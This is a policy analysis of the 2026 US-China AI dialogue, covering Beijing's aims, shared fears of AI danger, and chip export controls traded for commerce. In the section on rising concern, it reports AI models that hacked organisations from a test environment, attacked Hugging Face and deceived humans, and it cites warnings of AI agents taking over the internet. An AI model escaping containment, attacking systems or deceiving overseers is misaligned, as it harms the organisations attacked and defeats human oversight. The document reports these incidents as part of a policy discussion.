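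Washington's best response depends on what is driving the concessions on chips. If the cause is lobbying and trade, cancelling the AI Dialogue would not prevent them, but a law like Mast's might. If the cause is the safety talks, the obvious safeguard is to keep chips off the agenda. McGuire wants strict chip controls and a dialogue that leaves those controls out, so his advice applies in either case, but it requires a president who also refuses to discuss chips with Xi outside the dialogue.

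## What Beijing wants from AI talks

American critics of the talks disagree about whether Beijing wants chips. Chinese officials rarely mention chips when they explain the AI Dialogue. They present it as part of "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi put forward in Beijing in May 2026 and repeated in Washington and Shenzhen. Chinese statements and scholarship point to three aims: recognition as an equal, relief from technology restrictions, and protection from real dangers. A deal could achieve one of these aims without advancing the others.

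### The meaning of "strategic stability"

In nuclear strategy, strategic stability means that neither side can gain by striking first. Beijing applies the term to the whole relationship. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained its four parts on 15 May, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026):

- Cooperation is the "mainstay" of the relationship.
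- Competition stays within limits and does not become zero-sum.
- Differences stay manageable, and each side keeps its policy steady and honours its word.
- Both sides can count on peace.

Wang then said his "bottom line" was that each side must abide by the three joint communiqués, which date from 1972 to 1982 and deal largely with Taiwan, and respect the other's political system, core interests and "right to development". These duties apply to both sides, but they would mostly restrain the United States, which sells arms to Taiwan and limits the technology that China can buy. Wang did not mention chip controls, but a policy meant to hold back Chinese AI is hard to reconcile with a right to development. Americans could make the same objection to China's rare-earth licences.

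The formula is also Beijing's answer to the label "strategic competitor", which Washington gave China in 2017. Wu (2025), who studies arms control at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, calls that label "highly misleading" in *The 2025 Busan Meeting* because it treats any Chinese gain as an American loss. Wu thinks Americans wrongly assume that China dislikes the label because it misunderstands or fears competition. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote after the May summit that the two countries should be partners rather than rivals, according to policycn's *'constructive strategic stability'*.

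According to Clarke (2026), top Chinese leaders use set phrases like this one to define their agendas and to signal that policy is shifting. Lower-level officials can then justify a proposal by showing that it fits the phrase, so a ministry that wanted to share safety tests with Americans could now cite this one as an approved reason.

### How AI came under the formula

AI was a late addition to Beijing's public statements on the May talks. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi named trade, health, agriculture, tourism, law enforcement and contacts between citizens as areas for more cooperation, but not AI. Wang's long briefing the next day covered Iran, Ukraine and student exchanges and also left out AI. The ministry confirmed the plan for AI talks only on 19 May, after Bessent had described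 it on television.

By September, AI was among the outcomes China and the United States had agreed on, though not a prominent one. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists strategic stability first and the AI Dialogue seventh of eight. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue on AI "integral to" strategic stability, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

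AI talks have some value to Beijing even if they never produce a safety measure, because they show that its relationship with Washington works. A relationship based on cooperation needs examples of it, and AI is a field where rivalry could easily become zero-sum.

Beijing may cut back AI talks to show displeasure about something else, as it did with climate talks in 2022. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" avoids this problem because each country reduces risks regardless of what the other does.

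Beijing evidently does not break off contact over every new restriction. On November 16, Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips. Asked the same day about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI but added that the two sides were in contact about the coming summit, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Three days later, Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety, though the November AI round remains unconfirmed.

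### Recognition as an equal

Of Beijing's aims, recognition as a peer has the most consistent evidence. By September the Chinese version of the formula included the words "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". At the White House, Xi opened his remarks on AI by saying that both countries have strong capabilities, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's AI governance centre interpreted Bessent's May interviews as the first time Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor in AI. That interpretation goes further than Bessent did, since he spoke of "two AI superpowers" but also called the Chinese "substantially behind us".

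The White House has claimed that both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence". Asked on 26 September about Washington's use of the term, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "respects" the American wording and that all parties could discuss the matter further, according to Xinhua. The reply did not contradict the White House's claim, but it did not commit China to the term either.

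Washington gives up almost nothing by offering courtesy of this kind, but it would give up far more by sharing authority over the rules. On 23 October Wang said the two countries should do more than guard against risks and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). When Bessent spoke in May of spreading American values through AI, the Fudan researchers saw a bid to control the norms. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. A joint standard for testing models would give Beijing some say over American companies' products, and few in Washington have shown any interest in that.

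Beijing also has to reconcile its pursuit of equality with Washington and its promises to other countries. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position on AI. The reporter said China had long favoured a broad, multilateral approach and had recently set up an international organisation for cooperation on AI, yet the new channel seemed closer to the narrow American idea of safety warnings between selected parties. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance, according to the Russian agency Sputnik, but he did not address the comparison. China would probably like to be one of two leading powers in its dealings with Washington and the advocate of all countries at the UN, but any detailed bilateral rule would make it harder to be both.

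### Relief from technology restrictions

At the White House, Xi said the right course in AI was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He named no American policy, but chip controls are the most obvious example of such guarding. China's delegation had complained openly about the controls in Geneva in 2024.

The Fudan researchers are more direct, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. The argument has some force, because an outsider can count licences and shipments but cannot easily check whether a government means what it says about safety. It also suits China, since it judges American sincerity by something China wants. The three are research assistants at a university centre, so their article is better evidence of how Chinese specialists see the issue than of what Xi would accept.

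Beijing also cares what kind of relief it gets. Under US rules from January 2026, the government takes a share of the revenue from certain chip sales, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. The researchers say this raised Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. They argue that accepting the terms could also mean accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. They think China is unlikely to treat "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

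This creates a problem for any plan to trade chips for safety in stages. Suppose Washington licensed 50,000 chips each quarter for as long as China kept dangerous models closed. An American negotiator would see a sensible precaution, because the United States could stop the deliveries if China cheated. On the Fudan argument, a Chinese negotiator would see a quarterly reminder that Washington decides how much computing power China may have. Beijing might prefer that Washington repeal a rule, but that is much harder for Washington to promise and for Congress to accept.

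Beijing made the first agreements without getting relief from chip controls, however. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Washington kept chip controls out of its September proposal for the system. Beijing agreed to a channel within a week. The two sides still disagreed about AI chips and export controls after Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China seems willing to talk, and to accept an undefined duty to communicate, without relief. Nobody has tested whether it would also accept a burdensome limit without relief.

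### Protection from real dangers

Xi's September remarks also contain the clearest safety language of any Chinese summit text. He said the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and that humans must keep control of it. In Shenzhen, he called for closer coordination against safety risks and repeated the point about control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

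"Human control" can mean several things. An engineer might take it to mean that a model cannot escape its test environment or resist being switched off. A general might take it to mean that an officer approves each strike. A Party official might think first of the state's control over how the technology affects society. Xi's statements are compatible with all three meanings, so Beijing can easily repeat them with little risk of breaking them.

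The Fudan article argues more specifically that both countries have a national security interest in keeping terrorists and criminal networks from using AI for cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. It also explains that this danger came first because Bessent's focus on non-state actors moved the conversation away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could accept as shared. That focus makes agreement easier, but it also lets a Chinese official endorse the goal without accepting any limit on the Chinese state.

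The researchers add that many risks show up only after a model is widely used, including across borders. If so, the pre-release testing that Bessent wants to discuss would miss some of the problems, and the two governments would need to stay in contact after release.

### Is the safety language for show?

Some American analysts, including Ryan Fedasiuk, argue that Beijing talks about safety to look responsible, gain time and weaken the case for chip controls, and that it has no intention of restraining its own developers.

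Speeches cannot settle whether a government is sincere, because it would make them in either case. Suppose a sincere government would call for human control of AI 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. An observer who began with even odds would be only 51% confident of sincerity after hearing the speech. Now suppose a sincere government would make a real sacrifice 40% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. The same observer, judging by the sacrifice alone, would be 89% confident. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why conduct is better evidence than wording, especially when it requires a sacrifice.

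| Conduct to look for | Why it would be telling | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for extreme dangers at home | It takes effort and wins little credit abroad | Shanghai AI Lab has built such tests, but Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapons requests less reliably than American models did |
| Keeping dangerous models closed | Chinese developers would lose users and influence | Tech Policy Press reports a move towards requiring this |
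| Defining a reportable incident | Beijing would then have something to disclose | A state-media account raised the questions in October, but the two sides have published no definition |
| Sending technical experts with authority | They could make commitments and explain methods | Trade negotiators led the New York talks |
| Reporting a serious Chinese incident | It would reveal a weakness to a rival | The channel does not exist yet |

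China's domestic AI rules count against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that Beijing is interested only in foreign opinion. China regulated AI well before the summits of 2026. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. Beijing would have little need for such assessments, or for the incident reporting that RAND found in its AI rules, if foreign opinion were its only concern.

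China's AI regulation is weak evidence of concern about pathogens, because much of it protects the Party from unwelcome content. The 2023 measures, for example, forbid output that undermines state power. But the regulation does show that Beijing has the means to act, since a regulator that can make developers filter political content could also make them filter instructions for a weapon. If dangerous Chinese models kept appearing, Beijing could not plausibly blame a lack of authority over its companies. Even a rule against openly releasing the best models would not clearly show concern about safety, since China might also want to keep its technology from competitors.

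Beijing could also be sincere about AI's dangers and work hard on safety at home, yet use the AI Dialogue mainly to steady relations with Trump. The first three rows of the table mostly concern its sincerity about the dangers, although a definition of an incident would also help the talks. The last two rows concern its sincerity about the talks, where the record is thin. A good early sign would be for Beijing to name a technical official whom the US could call and who had permission to answer questions. If Beijing kept sending delegations that only repeated its position on chips, Fedasiuk's view would look much stronger.

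Chinese observers also have reasons to doubt how much the talks can achieve. Hours before meeting Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice, Stan reported. The same month, he called fears about AI a hoax. The Fudan researchers considered the political and technical conditions for comprehensive cooperation limited, and valued the talks largely for keeping communication open. The Tsinghua scholar who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" preferred narrow steps. Neither source recommends staying away from the talks.

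### What Beijing has left unsaid

Chinese officials have said little in public about specific American proposals. Xinhua gave AI one sentence in its report on the New York talks and did not mention the proposed alert system. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked Guo to confirm Bessent's statement that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline. Guo referred the reporter to earlier announcements and the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026) ("Have China and the US agreed to set up an emergency hotline on AI safety?").

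China's own list of results confirmed the channel two days later, so silence from the Foreign Ministry is weak evidence of refusal. Guo may have been waiting for the leaders to finish, or the ministry may not have had the authority to answer questions about a negotiation that trade officials were running.

Beijing has said less about exchanging testing methods. Bessent proposed the exchange in November at a dinner in New York where China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. Xie called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for managing differences carefully. In ifeng's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' with China at the Shenzhen APEC meeting"), he did not take up the testing proposal or the incident channel.

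The military pledge that Bessent reported from Shenzhen is the most important case. Xinhua's report of the meeting contains nothing about armed forces, weapons or an agreement on either. Xi's general phrase about human control could cover a military commitment, and Beijing may have left the details to its defence officials. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If Beijing never puts the pledge in its own words, it could later say that Xi endorsed only the general principle.

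## Whether both governments fear the same AI dangers

A vague promise is easier to trust when each side has its own reasons to keep it. Fear of AI could be one such reason, but neither government showed much of it at Busan. By September 2026, officials on both sides were talking about the dangers. A deal depends on whether those dangers worry both governments enough to give something up, since many limits on AI would also slow a government relative to its rival.

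### How the worry grew

The AI model Mythos exposed major weaknesses in software, and banks and other companies hurried to repair their networks, according to a Reuters story that The Daily Signal carried in May. US officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets.

Defenders have a harder job than attackers. A bank has to get a patch, test it and install it on thousands of machines, while a thief with the same model needs to find only one machine the bank missed. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to selected partners, which gave defenders a head start. That advantage would end once someone released a similar model with fewer restrictions, and Singer expected Chinese models to reach comparable abilities soon.

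Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to ensure they fixed their weaknesses, and planned to do the same with regional and community banks. He told CNBC he was confident of a "smooth transition". But he expected Google and OpenAI to make similar jumps in ability, so guarding Mythos alone would not be enough. He had this danger in mind when he discussed AI with Chinese officials in May, and American companies were already paying to reduce it.

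In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations from a test environment. The Associated Press wrote in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) that the year's hacks had shown that AI agents can conspire to deceive humans. The July incidents also suggested that a developer might lose track of its own models during a routine test.

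The leaders of AI laboratories then began to call for slower development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case in an essay that cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that a slower pace was worth the drawbacks, and said the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination".

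Others at Anthropic were more pessimistic. One researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher estimated a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

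Trump's circle distrusted these warnings. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI. The suspicion has some basis, because rules against open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones. But it doesn't account for the July attacks, which embarrassed the companies that disclosed them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism, but a warning is usually more believable when it hurts the person giving it.

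### Trump's statements, September to November

Trump's public position fluctuated. On Sunday 13 September, in Ireland, he warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he posted that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He compared the warnings to those about climate change and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

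On 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was to lead it. The group would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), although it looked like a concession to people worried about AI.

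In early November, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the dangers of AI were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he feared that regulation would leave the United States in "a deep second position" because, in his view, China does not restrict its own companies (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He was wrong about China, which has required security assessments for some generative AI services since 2023.

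On 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In the excerpts quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he named no rule he wanted to withdraw or introduce.

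Reports differ over one word of that speech. Both of these outlets quote it as "robust", and Prokerala took its quotation from White House press pool reports. The Turkish news agency Anadolu translated the word as "globalist" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China"). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also says Trump opposed global regulation.

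Which word Trump used matters for a deal with China. If he said "globalist", he was repeating what he had told the United Nations in September, and he might still accept a strict pact between two governments. If he said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules from any source. Either way, he went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" AI, a phrase broad enough to cover most limits on developers.

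### What Washington could offer

Trump's September and November remarks overlap. He doesn't believe that AI will take over, and he will tolerate some guardrails, but none that might end America's lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland. Basu calls him an AI accelerationist "from the start" who has come to see the AI boom as his own.

A president with these views can offer Beijing little that would slow American companies down. A pause in training the largest models seems out of reach, as does a law requiring every developer to pass a test before releasing a model. He could agree to compare test methods, send warnings about incidents and repair shared software, because these steps would barely burden American developers. For the same reason, Beijing would probably give little in return.

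Trump is more willing to restrict one company than a whole industry. In the "hoax" posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He could therefore more easily promise Xi to block a particular dangerous model than to impose a general rule, but China would then have to trust his judgement about which models were dangerous.

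His complaint about China also leaves room for a deal. If he objects to guardrails because he thinks China has none, a pact that put the same guardrails on Chinese companies would answer the objection. American officials could start by telling him what Chinese law already requires.

### Comparing the dangers

Both versions of the September summit text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, mention only "risks and benefits" and name no danger. The leaders and their officials have been more specific elsewhere.

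| Danger | Washington | Beijing | What a joint limit would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorists using AI | Bessent's main subject since May | Xi wants to prevent "misuse and abuse" | Tighter control of who can use powerful models |
| Loss of control | Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax, while Bessent wants human judgement "firmly in command" | Xi wants AI always under human control | Stronger containment, and perhaps slower development |
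| Military use | Bessent reported a pledge to keep humans involved | Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions no pledge | Limits on each country's own forces |
| The other country's AI | Falling behind China | Losing access to chips and to the best defensive tools | Nothing that both would accept |

The two governments' fears overlap most clearly in the top row. A gang that attacks a bank's payment system is an enemy of both governments, and acting against it weakens neither army. Analysts told ABC News that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both countries. Singer similarly argues that people anywhere can misuse a model, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

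Even where both governments fear the same danger, cooperating can mean giving up intelligence access. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a router that both countries use. Both governments want to keep gangs out, but American intelligence officers might prefer to leave the flaw in China's routers so they could use it themselves. If Washington reported the flaw to Beijing, it would lose a way into Chinese networks. Beijing would face the same choice with flaws its own models found. Each government would report a flaw only if it feared the gangs more than it valued the access.

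China would also have to give up more than the US to control who uses a model, because its developers would first have to stop publishing the weights of their best models. A shared fear of terrorists could be enough for the two governments to exchange information about attacks and software fixes, but Beijing would have to be much more afraid, or receive some compensation, to accept a limit on open weights.

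### Why loss of control is harder

The two governments have partly swapped positions on loss of control. In Geneva in 2024, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, and by their account the Chinese side treated it as almost theoretical. By autumn 2026, the American president was calling the danger a hoax, while a Chinese state-media account close to the negotiations called for the two sides to define a serious loss of control. China's interest may be shallow, but Washington can no longer assume that the US is more worried than China.

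The disagreement about probability affects how much each government would give up for a deal. For an official who accepts the Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, a measure that halves the risk lowers that chance by five percentage points, which would justify a large sacrifice. A president who puts the chance at zero would see no benefit in the same measure and would refuse even a small sacrifice for it. More talks with China would not settle this disagreement, because much of it is between Trump and the American companies.

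Slower development would also have to begin with the companies that are furthest ahead, most of which are American. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Altman also slowed his company's work, and said that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. If even the people asking for restraint worry about China, a president who doesn't share their fear of AI is unlikely to impose a slowdown.

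Containment is a more promising subject. Trump could object to an AI agent hacking an American company even if he doesn't believe in an AI takeover. Officials could treat escapes as security failures, compare how they happened and improve their test environments without agreeing on whether AI might destroy humanity. This would help with accidents like those in July, but it would do less about Amodei's other worry, that AI will soon build better AI faster than people can check it.

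### Why military use is harder still

In military affairs, each government fears the other. Both would suffer if a faulty system started a war over Taiwan, but a commander who waits for human approval may lose several seconds to an opponent who doesn't, so each side has reason to want the other's forces to be slower than its own. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the value both countries put on AI for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

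Bessent's focus on non-state groups avoids this problem but doesn't solve it. A model that can break into a bank can also break into a military network, and a government that keeps such a model away from gangs may still want it for its own hackers. Agreement about criminals is therefore weak evidence that the two sides could agree about their armed forces.

Xi's calls for human control of AI cover more than Bessent's concern with criminals and terrorists. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes. At the APEC meeting, Xi also called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged the region to adopt AI more widely. Trump speaks more bluntly than Xi about the AI race, but neither leader has offered to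 slow down.

### Does an American lead bring China to the table?

Bessent said in May that the talks were happening because America is ahead. He also called it "of utmost importance" to keep that lead.

The history is a poor fit for the idea that a larger American lead makes Beijing more willing to talk. Asia Society estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. The Geneva talks, held when the gap was wider, produced nothing, but in 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel.

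A narrower claim is better supported, that an American lead in one frightening ability may have mattered more than the overall gap. In 2024 no American model could do what Mythos does, so Beijing had less to fear from being behind. According to Lizzi Lee, Chinese officials came to worry that American companies would withhold powerful hacking tools from them. But the summits also gave both governments a reason to announce something, so the effect of this worry is hard to separate from that of the diplomacy.

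Bessent's argument would also apply if China had built Mythos first. American banks would have been exposed, and Washington would have had a strong reason to ask Beijing for talks. A government may want talks because it is behind, but that doesn't make the leading government willing to give anything up.

### The case for parity

The opposite view is that rivals restrain themselves more easily when roughly equal. Mallaby touched on this when he suggested that a stronger China might be stabilising. For example, suppose a thorough safety test delays each country's next model by three months.

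| Who delays | If the US starts 8 months ahead | If the US starts 2 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both | US leads by 8 months | US leads by 2 months |
| Only the US | US leads by 5 months | China leads by 1 month |
| Only China | US leads by 11 months | US leads by 5 months |

With an eight-month lead, American companies can run the test alone and stay comfortably ahead, so Washington doesn't need China's promise. China, meanwhile, may see a joint rule as a way to keep it eight months behind. With a two-month lead, Washington would test only if Beijing did too, which makes a joint rule much more valuable to it. But China could then take the lead by secretly skipping the test, so the two governments would need better ways to check on each other.

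Nuclear history gives each view some support. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States was still well ahead in 1963, when the two governments agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban after the Cuban missile crisis. They limited their long-range missiles only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel resemble the modest steps of 1963.

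### How close the two countries are now

McGuire's estimate of the gap matches the first column of the example and Asia Society's is close to the second, so it isn't clear which column is closer to the truth. If McGuire is right, Trump can adopt guardrails now without China's consent and still keep the lead. If Asia Society is right, he has a reason to seek a joint rule before the lead disappears. Neither estimate supports his suggestion that guardrails would put America in "a deep second position", unless the guardrails delayed American companies for a long time without delaying Chinese ones.

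The risk of attacks by criminals depends less on the size of the gap than on what Chinese models can already do. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company's previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

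Moonshot made its product worse at something customers might want, which is better evidence of concern than a speech. This contradicts Trump's portrayal of Chinese companies as working without restraint. But one company's decision is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot cannot revoke their access.

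## Whether chip controls have been traded away

In most proposals for a wider bargain, Washington would offer China better chips, so any access Trump has already granted leaves him less to offer. Critics predicted that he would give up chip controls for commercial gains and get nothing on safety in return. From April 2025 to November 2026, Washington changed its rules on chips and their buyers at least seven times. Some of the changes were part of an exchange with Beijing, but the largest loosening apparently was not.

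### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia introduced the H20 for Chinese customers in late 2023. It cut the chip's computing power to comply with the export controls then in force but gave it strong memory, so the H20 is poor at training large models but good at running them. On 9 April 2025, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the chip to China. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day, shortly after China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths.

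Washington reversed its policy in July. Rhodium Group recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and that four days later the company announced it had been assured of licences to sell chips to China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from those sales.

Officials gave two reasons for the reversal. The first was that Huawei would have fewer customers if Chinese developers kept buying American chips. The second came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who suggested that the H20 was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. A month earlier, Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

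These statements conflict less than they seem to. Bessent spoke just after the June trade talks in London, and the administration could have changed its position by July. Lutnick also had a reason to exaggerate the link, because a decision made in exchange for magnets would look better than one made after a visit from Nvidia's chief executive. The H20 decision was probably only partly a trade, since China and Nvidia were both pressing for it.

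If it was a trade, Washington's concession was to relax a restriction it had imposed only three months earlier. Both governments had introduced licence requirements in April, and both then agreed to grant licences. Two American companies had agreed to pay the 15%, so it was not a Chinese concession.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July to answer questions about security risks in the H20 chip, and later discouraged companies from using it. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 also technically barred H20 installations, which gave regulators a legal means of keeping the chip out.

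### A rule that lasted six weeks

The affiliates rule, which Washington published on 30 September 2025, closed a gap in the US blacklist, the Entity List. A company on the list needs a licence to buy controlled American goods, but before the rule its subsidiaries did not need one unless they were listed too. A blacklisted chip designer could therefore set up a wholly owned company and order through it. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

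An ownership test would still have missed some buyers, because it does not catch a proxy if the blacklisted company owns less than half of it. Rhodium Group describes how Huawei used two obscure Chinese design firms as proxies to get parts for its AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

Beijing announced its widest rare-earth controls in October, and after Busan each side suspended its new measures for a year. The American rule had been in effect for about six weeks when its suspension began on 10 November. The Busan package also included soybeans and tariff cuts, and nobody outside the talks can say exactly which concession was traded for which.

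The timing still links the affiliates rule to China's export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, extended the rule's suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the newer rare-earth controls by two months. It also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

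China's Commerce Ministry said the step on the 16 entities carried out what the two sides agreed at the September trade talks. The American notice gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce, and the matching two-month terms are hard to explain otherwise.

The suspension of this rule is the clearest case of a control traded for commerce, and AI safety was not part of the trade. The US government can let the rule take effect again in January. In the meantime, a blacklisted company can again buy through a wholly owned subsidiary.

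### Why Trump opened H200 sales

Allowing sales of the H200 is a bigger concession, because the chip can train advanced models as well as run them and the controls on such chips date from 2022. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January, subject to security conditions, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Trump did not extend the offer to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

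The 25% charge is an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and those meant for China must first enter the United States, where the importer pays the tariff. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. As with the H20, the money does not come from the Chinese government.

Neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. The opening also had no expiry date and no matching Chinese measure, unlike the affiliates suspension. Three other explanations are possible:

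- **Lobbying.** Reuters notes that the decision followed months of persuasion by Huang.
- **A theory of competition.** In July 2025 Rhodium Group described a "sliding scale", under which Washington would allow better chips as Huawei improved, so that Nvidia could keep its Chinese customers. It thought this might lead to sales of chips more advanced than the H20, and five months later it did.
- **Goodwill towards Beijing.** Trump announced the sales about six weeks after Busan, and Reuters calls the arrangement a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing".

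Another decision that month gives the third explanation some support. The administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. Officials feared that sanctions would damage the trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The administration might have loosened a chip control for the same reason.

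But Beijing kept most of these chips out, which counts against the idea that they were a gift. The first two explanations fit that response and don't require a Chinese concession, so Washington seems to have approved H200 sales mainly for domestic commercial reasons.

### How many chips arrived

Because Beijing limited purchases, Nvidia had reportedly shipped no H200s to China by Trump's visit in May 2026, but sales started later that year. The figures below come from Reuters and the records that Brian Mast released, described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

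| Stage | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| Chips that Washington approved | More than 879,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval | About 600,000 |
| H200s that several big Chinese internet companies each obtained | About 10,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The approved total includes chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies, and critics have good reason to object to that. But far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres than Washington approved. At a guessed price of $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or about 9% of the approved number.

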